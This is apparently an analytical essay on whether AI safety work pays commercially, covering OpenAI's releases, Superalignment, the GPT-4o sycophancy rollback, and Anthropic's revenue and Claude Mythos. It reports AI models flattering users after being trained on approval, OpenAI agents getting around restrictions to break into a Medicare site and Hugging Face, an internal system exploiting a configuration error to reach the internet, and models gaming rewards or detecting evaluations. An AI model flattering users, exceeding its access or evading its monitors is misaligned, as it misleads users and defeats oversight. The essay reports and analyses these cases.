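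The two companies' victims also had different legal options. Garcia could identify the company that ran the chatbot, and she had her son's conversations as evidence and his death as the harm. State attorneys general could use consumer protection laws they already knew well. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes that the law firm representing Kentucky had helped lead the litigation over opioids and social media. Grok's antisemitic posts insulted millions of people, but American law rarely lets a member of a group sue over an insult to the whole group. The women in the altered photographs have a stronger claim, and some have sued. But each has to discover that the picture exists, and xAI can argue that the user who asked for it is to blame.

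Most of the women in the pictures had bought nothing from xAI, and the users who made the pictures got what they wanted, so pressure had to come from governments, which had conflicting interests. The American government had no investigation under way that would stop it from buying Grok, and state attorneys general can't cancel a Pentagon contract.

Both companies' penalties came long after the harm. Almost two years passed between Setzer's death and the settlement with his family, and Google's money arrived during that time. The EU's ban took effect eleven months after the worst of the Grok pictures and almost six months after SpaceX's listing. An executive or investor who expects to sell within a year or two can gain from a risky launch and leave the penalty to the next owner.

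That calculation may change for SpaceX, xAI's new owner, which has far more to lose than a start-up. Under the AI Act, fines for banned practices can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, which for SpaceX includes revenue from rockets and satellites.

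## OpenAI: safety promises and fast launches

Google held its chatbots back, and xAI launched Grok with few limits. OpenAI has taken both approaches at different times. In 2019 it withheld a text generator for fear that people would misuse it. In 2025 it launched an update to ChatGPT because users liked it, despite its own testers' doubts.

### GPT-2 and the charge of publicity

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It published a much smaller version instead.

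Some researchers called OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model a publicity stunt. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises how good it is, and outsiders couldn't test the full model to check. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, the decision annoyed many others because they couldn't reproduce OpenAI's results without the code and training details. The day after the announcement, fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). It made the case for releasing the model but left open whether OpenAI should have done so.

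In May OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions while it watched for misuse. MIT Technology Review reports that the February version was 8% of the full model's size and the next about a quarter. By August OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the versions it had published, and it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling replicated it that month. OpenAI released the full model in November. *GPT-2 1.5B release* describes the process as a "test case" for developers of more powerful models.

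The delay therefore gained a few months at most. OpenAI also gave up very little revenue, because it didn't start selling access to its models until 2020. GPT-2 shows that OpenAI was willing to be cautious when it had no customers.

### Six months of work on GPT-4

GPT-4 was a harder test because OpenAI had products to sell by the time the model was ready. In *Our approach to AI safety*, OpenAI said that after training GPT-4, it spent more than six months making the model safer before releasing it in March 2023. In the launch announcement, which Willison (2023) quotes, OpenAI credited this work with its "best-ever results (though far from perfect)" on factual accuracy, following instructions about style and staying within limits.

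Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in the Vox essay *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023) that this work gave OpenAI a commercial advantage. He cited OpenAI's internal tests, in which GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, to give factual answers and 82% less likely to respond to requests for forbidden content. But his main argument was that a company can't make money from a model it has had to withdraw, as happened with Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica. OpenAI had kept ChatGPT available without having to change it much.

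Belfield wanted other companies to copy OpenAI's methods. The company had removed unsuitable material from the training data and used RLHF with an automated grader that rewarded the model for refusing or answering for the right reasons. It let developers use the model only through its own servers, where it could filter answers and watch for abuse, and it paid for human and automated moderation.

His evidence doesn't separate safety from GPT-4's other improvements. The model was also much better at reasoning and programming, and customers may have paid for that. More factual answers help the buyer directly, while refusing forbidden requests mostly protects other people and OpenAI's reputation. Microsoft's Sydney also fits his argument poorly. It ran on GPT-4 and reached the public a month before OpenAI's own launch. Belfield suggested it was possibly an early version without the full safety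 training. Microsoft kept it online even after it threatened a journalist.

Waiting also hurt OpenAI less than it would hurt most companies. ChatGPT came out during those six months, so OpenAI was gaining users with an older model before it released GPT-4, and no competitor was selling anything as good. But Aviv Ovadya of Harvard, one of the outside experts who had searched GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour, said in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* (2023) that the model needed more robust testing.

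OpenAI gave both safety and competition as reasons for not revealing GPT-4's size or how it had built the model. Secrecy may slow a dangerous race, as Belfield argued, but it also protects the leading company's advantage. In an interview covered by Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other AI developers working on ChatGPT-like* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that other developers would not adopt some of OpenAI's safety limits. OpenAI also argued that safety and capability "should go hand in hand", because its most capable models were the easiest to steer. On that view, building a stronger model to sell can also count as safety work.

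### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI made a larger promise. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to a new team called Superalignment. The team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. It planned to build AI systems that could do alignment research themselves, because human researchers would not keep up as the models improved.

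The pledge did not cover chips that OpenAI acquired later, so the promised amount would fall below a fifth of the company's computing power as it grew. Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never come close to providing that amount and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI still had three years to make up the difference, but Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and the company disbanded the team.

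Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He added that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic.

The work on GPT-4 had produced a more accurate chatbot that OpenAI could sell within months. The Superalignment team was preparing for systems that didn't exist yet, and the chips it used could have served paying customers or trained the next product. A company that funds safety work because it is profitable will tend to cut long-term research like this first.

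### Shorter tests and an exception for rivals

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a faster model that could hold spoken conversations, in the same week that Leike resigned. The Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to test newer models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

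In its defence, OpenAI said that testing had become more efficient. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published that month, it said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had built automated tests to keep up with "this faster cadence", and experts would still do detailed checks. Automated tests are quick and easy to repeat, but they find only the faults that somebody has thought to test for.

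The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological weapons. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas of capability, and Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that it no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI also added an exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. As quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), it promised to do four things first:

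- confirm that the risks have really changed
- announce the adjustment publicly
- judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

A sensible argument for the exception is that holding back protects fewer people when a rival doesn't hold back. The same argument applied to Google's LaMDA once ChatGPT was public.

The third condition is weaker than it looks, however. Suppose five companies relax their safeguards one after another, and each raises the risk of a disaster by one percentage point. Each could honestly call its own contribution small, but together they would have added five points. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it met the condition, when it had a strong commercial reason to say yes. The exception makes the economists' collective action problem part of written policy, since it lets the least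 careful company influence the others' standards. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes a similar pressure in military sales, where OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal hours after the Defense Department cut its use of Claude.

### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

Ten days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

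OpenAI trains these updates with reinforcement learning, as it did InstructGPT, but the reward now combines many signals. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, or follows the company's written rules for model behavior. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI disclosed that the April update had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

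A simplified example shows how this can happen. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose the reward for an answer is

$$\text{reward} = (1-w)\,q + w\,u$$

where *q* is the score from the older signals, *u* is the score for user approval and *w* is the weight on approval. Someone asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9.

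| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Once the weight passes about 43%, flattery earns more, and training makes flattering answers more common. Nobody has to intend this.

Approval is a poor guide to quality here because people rate the response before they find out whether the advice was any good. The café owner, for example, enjoys the compliment months before losing the money. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

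OpenAI's checks before the launch had a similar weakness. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up ratings, preferred answers and use of the product with those of people using the old one. A model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well on these measures. The new version also did well on automated tests of its behaviour, but none of those that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

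Only the human testers noticed a problem. Some told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company relied on the favourable numbers instead, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's first account doesn't mention the testers' doubts, which the company disclosed three days later in its second account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the winning version, known inside the company as HH, made users more likely to come back every day, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, to discuss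 sycophancy. Anthropic had been testing its own models for sycophancy since 2022.

OpenAI completed the launch on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the update had gone wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let some users try updates early and to explain even small changes publicly.

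Within days, the market seems to have corrected the most visible part of this mistake, but not the rest. Altman acknowledged that the restored version, called GG, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and programming. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions.

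The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH can't have caused all of these cases, because it was available for only a few days. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. After GPT-5's release the company estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure doesn't show how many would have been ill without using ChatGPT.

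Customers had objected when ChatGPT's flattery became ridiculous, but many missed it once it was gone, and some complained that the safer model was cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen". He wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

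### Agents that broke into other systems

In 2026 OpenAI's agents began harming organisations that had nothing to do with the company's sales. The public learned most of the details only from OpenAI or the victims. In July OpenAI reported the break-in at Hugging Face. In September it published six other cases of misbehaving agents, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A week later the Australian government announced that an agent had broken into a website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme.

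In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. When the Medicare statistics site refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, it reached internal files and wrote its own files to a server. The site held health care statistics, not patients' records, and neither the government nor OpenAI found evidence that the agent had seen personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said three other government sites might have been affected. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) says the breach could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

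The breach happened on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, and took another 30 days to tell the government. It did so by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. The company said it had needed the time to validate and investigate the facts. Australia set up a task force that will consider, among other things, whether anyone committed a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, argued that governments should enforce their existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones about AI.

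Both break-ins happened while OpenAI was testing its models, so a later release date would not have protected Hugging Face or Medicare. The earlier disputes over GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were about when to release a model. Preventing this kind of harm means slowing down or securing development, which may cost a company more than a late launch because it delays every product that follows.

OpenAI did slow down. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had critical hacking abilities. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for strengthening its safeguards throughout training. It paused some of its model work and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite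 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), started rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

In September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the critical level. It was the first model OpenAI had placed there. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release it broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. The company warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The same week, Anthropic was loosening some of its safeguards because customers had complained about refusals.

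Caution had some commercial benefits for OpenAI. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to reassure investors and governments. OpenAI had also lost several senior safety staff, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that more researchers would have left without the pause. He expected the length of the pause to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check that a model is aligned.

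OpenAI was also asking for outside help. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) headlined their September article *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, industry insiders told Mills (2026) that it might be impossible to reconcile the race with safety.

### Staff who doubt that their models can be released

By November 2026 many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Mills's Axios report of 24 November drew on more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

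Their worry about training resembles the GPT-4o case. More capable models get better at cheating to obtain rewards in reinforcement learning, even if that means bypassing safety barriers. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious to users, but a company could have much more trouble noticing a fault in a model that misleads its monitors.

Some staff suggested keeping future models for internal use only. A company that did this would lose the revenue from selling them but could still use them for its own research. It would reduce misuse by customers but wouldn't stop a model from escaping during a test. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that secrecy doesn't make a model safe. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* reports that several employees also thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

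The executives can point to decisions that slowed them down. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. On 18 November OpenAI announced that it was holding back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time, and was demanding stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. But the September pause lasted less than two weeks, and by late November neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had said it would stop releasing its models.

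## Anthropic's sales to businesses and how much safety explains them

Anthropic has presented itself as the careful AI company since former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Its executives say safety helped bring in this money, and they are probably right about some kinds of safety work. But most of the growth seems to have come from a model that was good at writing code.

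### The race to the top

Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values. Anthropic plans to build models as capable as its competitors' and sell them as the safer choice, so that competitors have to copy its safety practices to keep their customers. Jack Clark, a co-founder, described the bet to Perrigo in a 2024 interview (*Inside Anthropic*): "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money".

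Dario Amodei compares the AI industry to the prisoner's dilemma because the market favors companies that take risks over careful ones. If customers valued safety enough to make up for its cost, each company would gain by being careful, whatever the others did.

This strategy needs a lot of money, partly because Anthropic's safety research depends on large models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the most serious dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One of these methods is constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, told Vox in 2023 that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the difficulty of experimenting on the most advanced models. Amodei said Claude 3 cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. He expected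 models in 2024 to cost about $1 billion, and on that trend the next generation would cost about $10 billion. Commercial success also gives Anthropic influence, because competitors have little reason to copy a company that takes no customers from them.

A company that builds advanced models to study their dangers also gives its competitors a reason to build faster. Anthropic at first seemed willing to stay a little behind. It wrote in 2023 that it had begun offering Claude to customers because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. By March 2024 Anthropic was selling Claude 3, which by some measures was the most capable model available to the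 public.

### What competitors copied

Of Anthropic's practices, the one most likely to have spread to other companies is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. The policy uses numbered levels, like those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said a level 3 model could let an unskilled person do work on biological or chemical weapons that would otherwise take something like a PhD in virology. Anthropic must then stop the model from helping with such work and protect it from theft. Amodei said other companies followed within a few months, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies.

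Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators could have led all the companies to adopt safety policies, so the others weren't necessarily copying Anthropic. It is also unclear whether customers influenced them, since a company can publish a safety policy to reassure governments or its own researchers. The policies are voluntary, and OpenAI's now allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards.

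OpenAI didn't follow Anthropic in two decisions that Observer described in June 2026. Anthropic gave only vetted organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, while OpenAI offered its competing product, Daybreak, in tiers based on how far it had verified the user. Anthropic also withdrew from a Pentagon contract, and OpenAI took over the work. In that case, Anthropic's caution led to more business for a competitor rather than encouraging it to be careful. OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's approach in September, when it planned to limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, though Astra's power was reason enough to do that even without Anthropic's example.

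### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic made its first expensive decision for the sake of safety when it had about 50 employees. It had trained the first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had been unsure how safe the model was and had not wanted to set off a race. In a podcast interview covered by Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he called the decision "very commercially expensive".

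Perrigo writes that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but gives no calculation. Amodei puts the delay at roughly six months. Most people waited longer, because only users Anthropic had approved could try the first Claude. The general public got Claude 2 in July 2023, more than seven months after ChatGPT's release.

Claude still has far fewer users than ChatGPT. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast from the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini. The late start can't explain the whole gap, because Google also started late. Google already had a huge audience, though, and Anthropic chose to concentrate on businesses. It is also unclear whether a company of 50 people could have handled as much demand as ChatGPT had.

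The delay didn't prevent a race, since OpenAI set one off a few months later. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had made the right choice, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Anthropic gained credibility with people who worry about AI safety, many of whom saw the decision as a sign that it would put safety before money. That may have helped it hire and keep researchers. Kahn reports that the company's mission made it easier to retain staff when Meta was reportedly offering experienced researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If the delay helped Anthropic commercially, it probably did so through hiring and retention, since few businesses can have chosen Claude in 2026 because Anthropic postponed a launch in 2022.

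### Revenue in the prospectus

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, in the prospectus for a share sale that put it on the Nasdaq the next month. According to The Indian Express, revenue in the first six months of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss of $693 million.

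More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the 12 months to September, compared with more than 950 in the previous 12 months. Sacra, an investment research site, puts the 11,900 customers' combined spending at $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue for the period. That is an average of about $2.2 million each.

The most striking number in the prospectus is net revenue retention, which measures how much more or less existing customers are spending:

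$$\text{net revenue retention} = \frac{\text{what last year's customers spend now}}{\text{what the same customers spent a year ago}}$$

Customers who have left count as spending nothing. Anthropic's figure was about 900%, so a group that spent $100 a year earlier was now spending $900. In June, analysts at PitchBook (2026) had estimated it at between 140% and 170%.

Total revenue rose about 14-fold and spending by existing customers about ninefold. The figures cover different periods, but together they suggest that roughly 9/14 of the revenue, or nearly two-thirds, came from customers Anthropic already had a year before. About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to how much they use Claude. A reputation for safety might persuade a bank to sign its first contract, but it explains less well why the bank uses Claude nine times as much a year later,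 unless good experience has led the bank to trust Claude with more work.

### Controllable models or better code

Anthropic's executives have said for years that safety helps the company sell to businesses. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many early customers were businesses that worried about a model doing something unpredictable or making up facts. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, said in an interview published by McDowell (2026) that no business wants Claude to hallucinate more, and that safety and sales were completely aligned "until pretty recently". She said they now conflict because customers want new models before Anthropic has finished making them safe, as happened with Mythos.

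Amodei also argues that selling to businesses gives Anthropic better incentives than selling to consumers. Companies that depend on advertising need people's attention, so they gain by making their products addictive. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o partly supports this argument, since users came back more often to the version that flattered them.

Kahn credits safety with winning business customers, but also writes that Claude won them "largely because it performs better than rivals at tasks businesses care about", especially coding. Figma, a design software company, chose Claude for a tool that builds working apps from written instructions because Claude's code was "consistently impressive", but kept using OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some office software because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better.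 The drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes. Of the customers whose reasons Kahn gives, only Salesforce mentioned security.

The timing of Anthropic's growth also suggests that coding explains its sales better than safety does. According to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), Anthropic employee Boris Cherny developed the programming tool Claude Code as a side project, and it became so popular inside the company that Amodei asked him whether he was forcing engineers to use it. Anthropic released the tool in February 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from $1.4 billion in March to nearly $4.5 billion in July, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. The company had already been known for its caution for years, so its reputation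 can't explain why sales took off when they did.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the summer of 2026. Revenue had more than doubled between the first and second quarters, from $4.73 billion to over $11.5 billion, according to preliminary figures reported by Fortune (2026). In the third quarter it rose about 45%, to $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks the main reason was that Anthropic's models had become less impressive compared with OpenAI's. If so, many customers were paying for performance and would switch to a competitor that offered more of it. But thezvi also mentions problems with data retention in the model Claude Fable, and customers who object to those care about one kind of safety.

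Sales channels also mattered. Amazon has built Claude into its cloud service, the largest in the world, so its customers can easily use the model with their own data. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a prospectus passage about people who try Claude on their own and then press their employers to adopt it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers.

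Anthropic's claims about the commercial value of safety are more cautious in its prospectus than in its executives' statements. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors new models drive customers' use of Claude, and therefore its revenue, and that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. Anthropic still said it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, a claim it makes in the present tense on its website ("the market agrees"). The prospectus is probably the better guide to what Anthropic knows, because investors can sue if it is misleading.

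The explanations based on control and coding partly overlap. Programmers need a model that follows instructions and doesn't invent functions, and alignment training helps with that. But OpenAI and Google train their models on human feedback too. Anthropic's alignment work could explain why customers preferred Claude only if it was better than theirs, and the choices of companies like Figma can't show whether it was.

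### Asking the buyers

In the best-known survey of how much businesses use each company's models, the investment firm Menlo Ventures found that Anthropic had about a third of the business market, compared with 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the numbers, pointing out that it has more than a million business customers. Kahn doesn't describe the survey's sample or questions. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* mentions a Menlo survey of 495 American business decision-makers, but that may be a different survey. Even if the shares are right, they don't show why businesses chose each company's models.

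A survey by Futurum Group, a research firm that works for technology vendors, comes closer to measuring buyers' priorities. *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that among 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026, the leading measures of success for AI were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). These buyers could still have considered safety when choosing a supplier. A hospital, for example, might judge a scheduling system by the hours it saves but reject any supplier that failed its privacy review.

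A willingness-to-pay experiment would separate these motives better. Researchers could offer buyers a choice between two equally accurate models with different prices and safeguards, and measure how much extra they would pay for each safeguard. Buyers might pay a lot for a promise to keep company data private and almost nothing for a test of whether the model could help make a virus.

### Which kind of safety customers want

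When businesses say they want safe AI, they usually mean AI that protects them by giving reliable answers, keeping their data secure and resisting manipulation. A bank, for example, doesn't want an outsider to trick its chatbot into revealing a customer's account details. Kahn reports that many business customers think Claude is harder to manipulate into breaking its rules than other models, and that independent safety benchmarks support this.

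Resistance to manipulation can protect other people too. Anthropic uses separate AI models, which it calls constitutional classifiers, to screen users' prompts for attempts to defeat Claude's safeguards and to check Claude's answers against written principles. This kind of defence can stop a prankster from making a shop's chatbot produce hate speech, a benefit the shop pays for. It can also stop a terrorist from getting instructions for a biological weapon, which protects the public at no charge.

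Anthropic presents the RSP to business buyers in an information sheet, alongside constitutional AI. But most of these buyers gain little from the RSP's protection against catastrophe. In early 2025 Amodei expected Anthropic could block a "very narrow range of dangerous tasks" without making its models less commercially viable. By September 2026 customers were complaining about refusals, and Anthropic loosened some safeguards.

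Anthropic paid a team to work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Amodei said this work had no commercial value for about the first four years, and Anthropic published all of it, so competitors could use it for free. Anthropic has also disclosed that safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026.

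Protecting outsiders can also reduce sales directly. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Some of these customers may have broken only a commercial rule and posed no danger. Anthropic keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them, so catching them faster would reduce its revenue.

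### Would customers notice?

Sceptics doubt that customers reward safety, because few seemed to care when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024. By late 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. On this view, safety is like a company's environmental record, which affects what only a small number of people buy.

The usual reply is that the comparison doesn't fit because a company's good environmental record doesn't change the product its customers get, whereas an aligned model does what they ask. Losing the Superalignment team didn't change ChatGPT's answers that week, so customers had no selfish reason to leave. They might have one if one company's agents regularly worked against their users and another's didn't.

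That would help a careful company only if buyers could tell it from a careless one before something went wrong. They can't judge this themselves, but they could rely on a government institute or another independent tester, as airline passengers rely on inspectors. Testers may not be able to tell either, though. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Wang and Soni, warns that models may detect when someone is evaluating them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

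## Claude Mythos: a model held back for four months

Anthropic had about 50 employees and no products for sale when it held back the first Claude in 2022. In February 2026 it again had a model ahead of its competitors', but by then many large companies were waiting to pay for its next one. Anthropic did not sell a version to the public until June, because the model was unusually good at breaking into software. Most victims of cyberattacks are not Anthropic customers, so the delay shows what a company may give up to protect people who don't buy from it, and what it can get in return.

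### From February to June

Dario Amodei gave the February date in an October post on X, described in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026). The public first heard of the model, Claude Mythos, when draft blog posts about it were found in a data store that Anthropic had left public, according to Fortune (2026).

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access. Anthropic did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it hoped to sell similar models once it had safeguards that could block their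 most dangerous answers.

On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which combined a Mythos-class model with new safeguards. Glasswing partners got the same model with fewer limits, under the name Mythos 5.

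Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when, on 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic shut both down for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, so most customers waited almost five months, apart from those three days.

### What the model found

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some let an attacker crash a machine, steal data or take control. Finding these flaws used to take skilled people a long time. Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also worked out, without human help, how to exploit many of them. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting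 the problem.

In a May update on the project, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, then checked 1,752 of these by hand. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094, or 62.4%, were serious. If the same share holds for the rest, the total is

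$$0.624 \times 6{,}202 \approx 3{,}870.$$

Repairs went much more slowly. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. The delay gave defenders a head start, but attackers with a similar model could still exploit any flaws left unfixed.

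### What the delay cost

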